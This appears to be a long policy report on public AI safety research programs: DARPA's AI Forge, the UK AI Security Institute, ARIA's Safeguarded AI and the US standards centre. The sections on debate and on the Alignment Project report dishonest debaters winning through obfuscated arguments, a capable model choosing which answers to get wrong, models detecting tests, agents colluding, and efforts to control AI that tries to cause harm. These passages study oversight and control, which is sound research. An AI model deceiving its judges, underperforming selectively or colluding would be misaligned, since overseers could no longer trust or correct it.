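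On its *AI Forge* program page, DARPA offers companies that join more credibility on national security and a chance to influence how the next generation of AI will be verified. Delaney and colleagues had warned about a similar incentive for companies to design their own evaluations. Because the eight companies helped settle the list of challenges, we can't tell from the list what government would have chosen alone.

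Before the AI Action Plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, had also urged the government to name AI assurance and security as federal research priorities. Influence ran in several directions, much as it did when physicists took part in the military's summer studies.

### What the list leaves out

None of the fifteen challenges is about discrimination, misinformation or the effects of AI on jobs, though universities publish a good deal on the first two. The challenges also omit tests of whether a chatbot could help a member of the public make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. That omission is surprising in a national-security agenda, but other parts of government already work on this risk, including the nuclear agency that red-teamed Claude.

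None of the challenges is devoted to better ways of using human feedback in training, the largest subject in the companies' published research. DARPA mentions further training as one possible way to make models easier to steer, but takes little interest in making them more helpful to ordinary customers.

The list also rests on the assumption that the armed forces will use these systems. In the challenge on systems that keep learning in the field, DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to solve the resulting security problems. A safety researcher might first ask whether a military system should keep changing after testing. The engineers in the National Academies' fusion example would have to requalify their model after every change. AI Forge does fund work on the risks, but an applicant who concluded that nobody should deploy such a system would not be addressing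 the challenge DARPA set.

### Money, access and the second cycle

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, proposed several awards each year for projects lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. The government pays for computing separately and arranges access to advanced models.

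That access may attract researchers more than the money does. Universities usually can't get it on their own, and a one-year grant is too short to support a doctoral student through a degree. DARPA has also made larger awards for related work outside AI Forge. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University to develop tests of how robust language models are.

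Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request, which the agency took as proof of urgent national demand. But an expression of interest takes little effort, and Myers found that medical researchers mostly apply for targeted money when it fits their earlier work. Interpretability and red-teaming together already made up more than half of the safety papers in Silva's conference count, so many applicants could take part without changing subject. The launch letter also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. Better evidence of a shift would be a machine learning group moving into a subject such as certification and staying there after its year ended.

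The program's rules affect whose research it can influence. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers can fill other roles with approval. National laboratories are excluded, so Sandia's specialists in checking simulations can't join a team, even though DARPA wants evidence much like the kind they produce. But DARPA also wants teams to release their results under open-source licenses, which should make the results far easier for outsiders to build on than the nuclear agency's secret list of warning signs.

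DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in the second version, down from fifteen. One new challenge is controlling AI systems that do research and run experiments by themselves, which also concerns companies that use AI to build AI. A fourth research area, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, the same problem that Assured Autonomy addressed nearly a decade earlier.

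The first cycle has closed to applicants. The program's website listed 129 participating institutions in 2026, but no active projects and no published results.

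## The UK AI Security Institute: testing, safety cases and a fund for alignment theory

Unlike DARPA, which pays outside teams to do its research, the British government began by hiring AI researchers itself. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on the most powerful AI models, with an initial £100 million, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Two months later, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

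Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others came from intelligence. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. In mid-2026 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is double the rough estimate from 2025.

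The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, explains how the institute chooses subjects. The institute looks for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also asks whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on the solution.

The institute's staff had built more than 80 automated tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Because such tests often fail to show everything a model can do, security experts also worked with each model to see how far it could get with skilled help. The institute also planned experiments comparing less skilled people who had an AI model with those who had only the internet.

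### What changed with the name

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, and the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". When Sunak founded it, the government had promised to examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI.

| Subject | Plans of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
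|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse | Included | Included, though the agenda itself gives no details of the work on biology and chemistry |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, under autonomous systems |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | A subject of its own, human influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Absent |
| Misinformation | Part of societal impacts | Only as the mass spread of AI-generated content |
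| Fraud and other crime | No separate program | A subject of its own, with child sexual abuse material under exploration |
| Dependence on AI across the economy | No separate program | New for 2025, under societal resilience |

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies how AI affects society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. The government had earlier promised to deal with such harms, and Birtwistle could not see who would now do so. The fact-checking charity Full Fact also saw the change as downgrading ethics.

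Hogarth answered that the institute had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work would not change. Most of its work had indeed been on security, but it had also done some research on bias. In February 2024 it reported that language models gave different career advice to people from different backgrounds, and its 2025 agenda doesn't cover tests like that. Universities already published most of the research on bias, so the subject remained on the wider field's agenda after the institute dropped it.

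Other social research continued and in some ways grew. One study uses a game in which a player chats with a stranger, who may be lying, and tries to work out the stranger's gender. An AI can play either part, so the researchers can measure how well it deceives people and detects deception. A survey of more than a thousand people found that most British respondents wanted AI to disclose that it is not human and to avoid expressing emotions. The institute has also funded research on privacy and on whether AI agents might collude without anyone intending it.

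The institute's largest published study in this area appeared in Science in December 2025. Almost 77,000 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Few AI safety studies involve human participants, so the institute has expanded a neglected kind of work.

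Broadly, the institute kept the social harms that could affect anyone who uses AI and dropped those that fall on particular groups.

### Looking for the gap in a safety case

The institute's alignment team has tried most openly to change what other researchers work on. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute argues that researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and so leave other necessary work undone.

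The team's remedy starts from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Nobody can yet write a complete one for a very advanced AI, so the team writes a sketch that sets out every claim the argument would need and shows which ones lack support. It then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an established field, and to find and fund experts in that field who have never worked on alignment. A complexity theorist, who studies how much computation different problems require, could then contribute without first learning the whole subject of alignment.

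The team began with honesty because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge its safety. It also wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce the desired behavior if it has enough good data, computing power and time. The team thinks experiments on today's models may reveal too little about later ones, and that full formal verification, which the British funding agency ARIA supports, may be too hard.

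### Debate before a weaker judge

The team's main example is debate, a method Irving proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a person who knows less than either system picks the winner. Training rewards the winning system, in the hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

Suppose the question is the total of a ledger with 1,048,576 entries, far too many for the judge to add up. One system gives a false total. Its opponent objects, so the first system has to state a total for each half of the ledger. If the two totals add up to the false figure, at least one of them is also false, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 rounds only one entry remains, and the judge looks it up. The judge has checked 20 short additions and one entry instead of adding up over a million entries.

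The 2018 paper proved a more general result. Write J for the judge, who has limited time, and q for the question. If a single expert offers an argument x and nobody replies, the judge can settle questions of the form

there is an x for which J(q, x) accepts.

These form the class that complexity theorists call NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku. With two debaters taking turns, the form becomes

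there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … J(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts.

In other words, the first debater has an opening statement and then a good answer to whatever the opponent says. Questions of this kind make up PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The judge could never examine every possible game, but needs to see only one if both players play perfectly.

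Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 89% when two debaters chose them. This supports the basic idea, though recognizing a digit is much simpler than judging a scientific argument.

### Arguments too tangled to check

The proof assumes perfect play, which might take an impossible amount of computation. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this could let a dishonest debater win. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had come up in experiments with human debaters.

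Multiplying two 100-digit prime numbers gives a number of about 200 digits. A computer can quickly show that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the honest opponent has to guess which.

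There are about 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, so it takes about 332 halvings to narrow them to one. The opponent's chance of guessing right every time is practically zero. The judge therefore ends up testing a number that isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater wins without knowing where the flaw was. In this example the judge could run the quick test instead, but debate is meant for questions where the judge has no such shortcut.

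### The prover–estimator protocol

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind published an answer with Irving in June 2025. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to say which one is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

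For the 200-digit number, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing the factor. The prover can't beat that estimate because it has no more information about where the factor lies than the estimator does. The estimator's estimates therefore only have to be good enough that a prover with similar computing power can't improve on them, even if the estimator never finds the flaw.

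Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. Roughly, this means that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. Consider an argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance, the chance that they all hold is

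0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 99.99% for each step, it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Changing each step by less than a tenth of a percentage point has turned a doubtful claim into a likely one. Nobody could estimate the steps that precisely, so the guarantee does not cover this argument. The guarantee is better suited to conclusions that rest on several independent lines of evidence. Some true claims may have only fragile arguments supporting them, and an honest prover could fail to establish those claims.

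### The gaps that remain

Even a perfect protocol would support only one of the four claims in the team's sketch.

| What the developer must show | What is missing | Field that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the systems to play the game well | The proofs describe the best play, which training may never reach | Learning theory |
| The game rewards correct answers | Arguments may be unstable, and human judges make systematic mistakes | Complexity theory and cognitive science |
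| The system behaves similarly once people use it | Unusual inputs may bring out bad behavior | Interpretability and learning theory |
| Being right most of the time is enough | The errors may not be random | Learning theory |

The last gap matters even if the others close. A system that answers 99.99% of questions correctly would get 100 wrong in a million. In many jobs those errors might be tolerable if they were random, as learning theory usually assumes, but a sufficiently capable model might choose which 100 to get wrong.

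One reader of the team's plan did not expect debate to work but thought most of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The exception was systematic human error, which the reader feared was nearly as large a problem as alignment itself. Irving's team hopes to narrow this problem by assuming that people are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions and designing a debate that reports uncertainty when those questions could change the answer.

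None of this work is ready to use. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute still thought current safety methods had "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

Debate also originated outside government, at a company, and Irving brought it to the institute. The institute contributed by dividing it into problems for other disciplines and offering money for solving them.

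### Who joined the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, in the plan that later led to AI Forge. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* explains that the British fund supported research on how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and how to design one that doesn't try. Safety researchers usually call the first problem control.

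The AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas the safety community "currently underrates". My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first, at the theoretical end, followed by complexity theory and economics. The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define secure encryption in the 1980s, and Zico Kolter, who co-invented randomized smoothing.

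The AI Security Institute's alignment fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 winners in February 2026. By then other backers had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. The fund's priorities are therefore not purely the government's, and some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests.

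Public announcements describe nine of the projects well enough to classify them. Economists are working on two of these. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI, including cases where designers can make a system forget. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University are studying trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

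In a third project, from physics, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

Two more Stanford projects come from statistics and management science, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads the other project, on what data an AI agent needs to learn people's honest preferences.

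The remaining four went to people already in AI. One is at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund. Another supports five people for two years at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. The last two are at Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, and use Canadian government money.

By this count five of the nine come from outside AI, but that probably overstates the share, because the institute picked three of the nine to show how varied its portfolio was. Van Roy is also well known for work on reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, and Ganguli has studied the theory of neural networks for years, so the economists are the clearest newcomers.

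Researchers tend to stay close to their earlier work, as Myers measured in medicine. The institute makes use of this tendency by restating the alignment problem in the applicant's own terms. The economists Bergemann and Morris can go on studying incentives, much as the astrophysicists at Chicago went on studying exploding stars with money from the weapons program. But the economists' project is about AI alignment, while the astrophysicists never had to work on weapons.

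The fund may soon provide a better test of whether newcomers stay in alignment research. In February 2026 the institute planned to open a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page later said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. If the economists are still publishing on alignment after their first grants run out, the institute will have influenced research beyond the work it funded.

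### Inspect and the Trends Report

The institute's software has spread without grants. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running AI evaluations. The user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a way of scoring the results. Someone testing a coding agent, for example, could give it 50 broken programs and a sealed-off computer to work on, then count how many run correctly afterward. Another group can repeat the test on a different model by changing little more than the model's name.

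METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test advanced AI, decided to move to Inspect, although METR already had its own software. Epoch AI, a research group, has used Inspect to run benchmarks. All three chose to adopt a government tool, but they were already doing evaluations, so Inspect changed how they worked more than what they worked on.

AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, found that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often. The institute reports that the test has been downloaded thousands of times and cited by OpenAI and Anthropic.

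In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing more than 30 models. Models completed about half of the cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, up from less than a tenth in late 2023. On software tasks that take a person an hour, they succeeded more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years before. On tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60%, although these were controlled exercises.

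Protections against misuse had also improved. The institute's red team found weaknesses in every system it tested, but the time it needed to find one that allowed biological misuse had risen from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart, roughly a 40-fold increase.

The AI Security Institute has since updated some of these measurements. In 2026 it found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A university would struggle to produce a series like this, because it requires early access to many companies' models and staff who repeat the same tests for years.

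### More money, less certain access

The government plans to expand the institute. Its October 2026 budget package included an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's leadership was also changing. Jade Leung, who had helped build its research program, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors, and they signed an open *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

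The institute's access to models depends on the companies and, increasingly, on the US government, and funding cannot guarantee it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their September models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, since "they're American companies". Both companies had released the models two days before that report, so any weakness the institute found would be in a model that customers could already use.

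## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: public money for mathematical guarantees

The AI Security Institute can test only the models that companies let it see. Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backed work on a problem that needs mathematicians more than early access to models. ARIA looks for neglected subjects, and *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2024) presented mathematical guarantees for AI as one. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, became the first director of the resulting £59 million program, Safeguarded AI.

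Delaney and colleagues found that companies had published very little on such guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's founding plan, Dalrymple (2024) attributed this neglect to a common belief that guarantees are either impossible or too slow and limited to be worth pursuing. He thought testing could not replace them, because an evaluation covers a finite set of questions and customers will ask others.

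### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the approach. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who also became the program's scientific director, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Several of them had already proposed similar ideas separately. Four of them realized how much they agreed at the British government's Bletchley summit in 2023, which they call a key cause of the paper. The government had therefore helped advance the idea by hosting the summit, before ARIA funded any teams.

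The design has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the modeled world, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. This design checks the effects of an AI's outputs, whereas ordinary formal verification usually checks the outputs themselves.

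Suppose an AI decides each hour how much electricity to buy for a town's battery. Let s be the energy in the battery in megawatt-hours, u the amount the AI buys, d the amount the town uses and s′ the energy left after an hour.

World model: s′ = s + u − d, where 10 ≤ d ≤ 30

Specification: 10 ≤ s′ ≤ 90

The equation is simple physics, ignoring losses. The range of demand comes from the town's records and the engineers' judgment, and the limits come from the battery's manufacturer. The verifier has to cover every level of demand in the range. After an hour the battery could hold as little as s + u − 30 or as much as s + u − 10, so a purchase passes only if

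40 ≤ s + u ≤ 100

If the battery holds 35 and electricity is expensive, the AI may propose buying nothing. The verifier rejects this because heavy demand could bring the battery down to 5, but it would accept a proposal to buy 5.

The town still needs power when the verifier rejects a purchase, so something else has to take over from the AI. One option in Dalrymple's plan is a simple, provably safe backup controller. Here it could top the battery up to 40 when the charge is lower, and otherwise buy nothing. If the battery can take in 30 an hour, a charge that starts anywhere from 10 to 90 ends the hour between 10 and 80, so the same rule can be used again the next hour. The verifier checks each of the AI's purchases, so nobody needs to understand how the AI chooses them.

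Dalrymple called the arrangement a gatekeeper. For a real power grid, advanced AI would help experts write the world model and then search for the proofs, and people would audit the model and the specification.

### When the model is wrong

If a heat wave pushes demand to 35, a battery topped up to 40 falls to 5. The proof was correct, but it relied on a model that did not allow for demand this high. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the more general objection that the world may be too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough.

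They reply that engineers can include their uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A controller proved safe for n steps will then stay within its limits with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 8,760 hourly steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is about 99.1%, but if ε is one in 10,000, it falls to about 42%. The proof doesn't establish which value of ε is right, so engineers have to find out by comparing the model with reality, the same validation problem the weapons laboratories faced.

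They could also widen the range of demand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behavior. Nobody can predict it precisely, so the verifier would have to cover everything people might plausibly do. But if the range is too wide, no purchase can pass. If the town might use anything from 0 to 90, for example, each purchase must bring the battery to at least 100 in case demand is high, and to no more than 90 in case there is none.

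Another reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is not very convincing, because such an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

Their best argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They also want monitors that switch to the backup controller when incoming data contradict the model. The backup then needs a proof based on weaker assumptions. The simple rule for the battery would not be enough, because it relies on the same assumed range of demand.

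### What counts as harm

Limits for a battery are easy to write down, but harm to people is not. Dalrymple gives a sample specification for an AI controller, which in words is

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Somebody still has to define "harmed" mathematically, and the choice to compare the AI with doing nothing also matters. On a power grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and almost any controller would seem harmless by comparison. Engineers could compare the AI with the existing controller instead, but they could not prove that this is the right comparison.

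A simpler stand-in for harm may not solve the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such a measure can match people's judgments in normal conditions but stop matching them once an AI optimizes for it. They answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what people want. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

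Many useful machines need only a narrow specification. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it won't make certain pathogens, and engineers can require a driverless car to avoid collisions without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian. These examples make a good case for guarantees on machines with a limited job, but a much weaker one for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it.

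### How ARIA divided the work

ARIA split the program into three areas, each meant to refute one argument against the idea.

| Area | Argument to refute | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, later called tooling | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A shared language for models, specifications and proofs, with software to use it | Expanded to cover software, hardware and more |
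| Machine learning | AI that meets such a specification could not compete | £18 million for one organization | Canceled |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | Working systems for uses such as power grids and clinical trials | Mainly cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects |

The first area began with 22 theory projects. ARIA then offered £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK, two of them led from Oxford, received money in April 2025 to explore applications.

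Dalrymple wanted the first area's results to be public so that countries and companies could check one another's proofs. But the machine-learning group would have worked in strict secrecy, because its methods could also make AI easier to misuse.

### Why the plan changed

Applications for the £18 million grant closed on October 1, 2025, but ARIA never awarded it. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce. He had already concluded that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and a colleague suggested stopping the competition at once.

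ARIA later dropped the planned second round of work on physical systems such as power grids. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public much less if anyone can use an equally capable model without one.

Dalrymple had hoped that rival developers would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside guaranteed systems. In his simplified model, this could work if unrestricted AI could be made safe to use in less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of its economic value. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, judged a timely international agreement less likely in her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million into tooling and made cybersecurity the first application.

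This changed the problem as well as the method. ARIA had set out to guarantee that a powerful AI acting in the world would do no serious harm. It now mainly pays people to write software and prove it secure, as the US Air Force did in the 1970s, but with AI doing much of the work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The firewall would protect the public from people who use AI to attack these systems, but it would not limit what an AI does elsewhere. Some of the new work concerns AI systems directly, including a project on containing AI agents.

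The results so far are modest compared with the original aim of a gatekeeper in everyday use. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and began working with industrial partners. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable.

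### Cheaper proofs and the remaining objection

The usual practical complaint about formal verification was that it took too much work, since even experts working on seL4 averaged only a few lines a day. AI has made this complaint much weaker. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a 2025 test in which ordinary language models had to write a program for each of 12,504 specifications and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Newer models have probably raised those rates.

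Real software is harder than a test exercise, but Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, gives an example from early 2026. Researchers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, in Lean. They proved that for any file x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x

People don't have to trust the AI, only the program that checks its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a simple checker takes a few hundred lines of code.

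Making proofs easier to produce doesn't ensure that a specification is complete, as the equation also shows. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The equation also doesn't cover a malicious file that the compressor never produced. A programmer would notice the first gap immediately, but gaps in the specification of an operating system or a power grid are much harder to spot. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an outside analysis, likewise expects better AI to remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers.

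ARIA's cybersecurity projects therefore use red-teaming to look for what the proofs miss. A team spends six weeks building and proving a component, then an independent red team with full access to its work spends a week attacking it. After a week of review, the builders choose their next target. Each team typically has two to four people and may budget an average of up to £200,000 for computing per eight-week cycle, so part of the cost of proof has shifted from experts' time to computing.

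Software is also one of the easier things to specify well. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to exploit something the code does, and engineers can describe what code does far more completely than they can describe a city. But ARIA cites estimates that such network attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from methods such as tricking employees or compromising a supplier, which a proof about the code would not stop.

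So the cost objection is now much weaker, at least for software, but the objection about specifications remains and may matter more than before. If AI can prove almost anything people ask it to, the remaining mistakes will mostly be in what they asked it to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them.

ARIA can take little credit for proofs becoming easier to produce, since Dalrymple canceled the grant expecting companies to make such progress anyway. He hopes the program will influence companies by giving them free tools and difficult problems for training models. A proof checker is well suited to this training because a model can't get its work accepted by passing only a few test cases.

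### Mathematicians and logicians

The program did bring in people from outside AI safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists theory projects by teams from computer science, logic and probability. At least nine of the 22 project titles refer to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, while only eight mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. Filippo Bonchi of the University of Pisa, for example, leads a project called "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics". ARIA also funded six teams with backgrounds including economics, law and philosophy to study how the technical work should fit with society's values and institutions.

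Some of the researchers had worked on AI safety before. Alessandro Abate of Oxford helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Vanessa Kosoy already worked on the theory of AI safety. Many of the others could probably stay close to their earlier research, but ARIA tied its theorists' work to its own mission by asking them to produce one shared definition of the languages its tools would use.

Seven of the 22 projects have closed, and the program is due to end in 2027. If the project leaders keep working on guarantees for AI without ARIA's money, the agency will have changed what they consider worth studying. The program's turn to cybersecurity makes this harder to judge, because a logician who spends the next decade verifying ordinary software would be following ARIA's current agenda without working on AI safety.

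## The US centre: from AI safety to national-security testing, partly in secret

The US government's main body for testing AI has changed its name twice, but much of its daily work has stayed the same. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards body, NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

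### Three names

In 2024 the institute set out to advance the science of AI safety across risks including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. That November it founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and red-team models together in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They also wanted to keep America's lead in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking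 part.

The turn toward national security therefore began before President Trump returned to office. Lutnick mostly changed the center's other subjects. Under the mission list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Individual rights are no longer on the list. The word "demonstrable" also seems to favor harms that a test can show today over less certain ones, such as people losing control of an AI.

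The center now treats foreign AI as a separate subject. It assesses adversaries' models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and tracks which country is ahead in AI. In 2024 the institute was helping to bring the world's AI safety institutes together, but the center now also represents the US abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The center's third name changed much less. Its mission list is the one from 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". At a White House lunch in September 2026, Trump said he was officially renaming AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" was inaccurate, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) presents the new label as part of an effort to improve the technology's image. Researchers usually reserve the word for a system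 far beyond human ability, but officials now use it for any AI.

### The AI Action Plan's seventeen tasks

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also led to AI Forge, gave the centre seventeen tasks. NIST's recruiting page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, groups them into security research, national-security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards.

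Some of the projects on the page continue work from other parts of government. One is about whether anyone can reliably detect backdoors in a model, the question IARPA had spent years on in TrojAI. Others cover whether a benchmark is statistically valid, how well one AI can grade another's answers, and how to estimate the uncertainty of a test result. The weapons laboratories had asked similar questions about their simulations.

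The center also works on "uplift", which in its list means the extra productivity an AI gives workers. Safety researchers mostly use the word for the extra help an AI gives someone trying to build a weapon.

### Company agreements

Companies choose whether to let the centre test their models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for making the results public and did not cover other leading developers.

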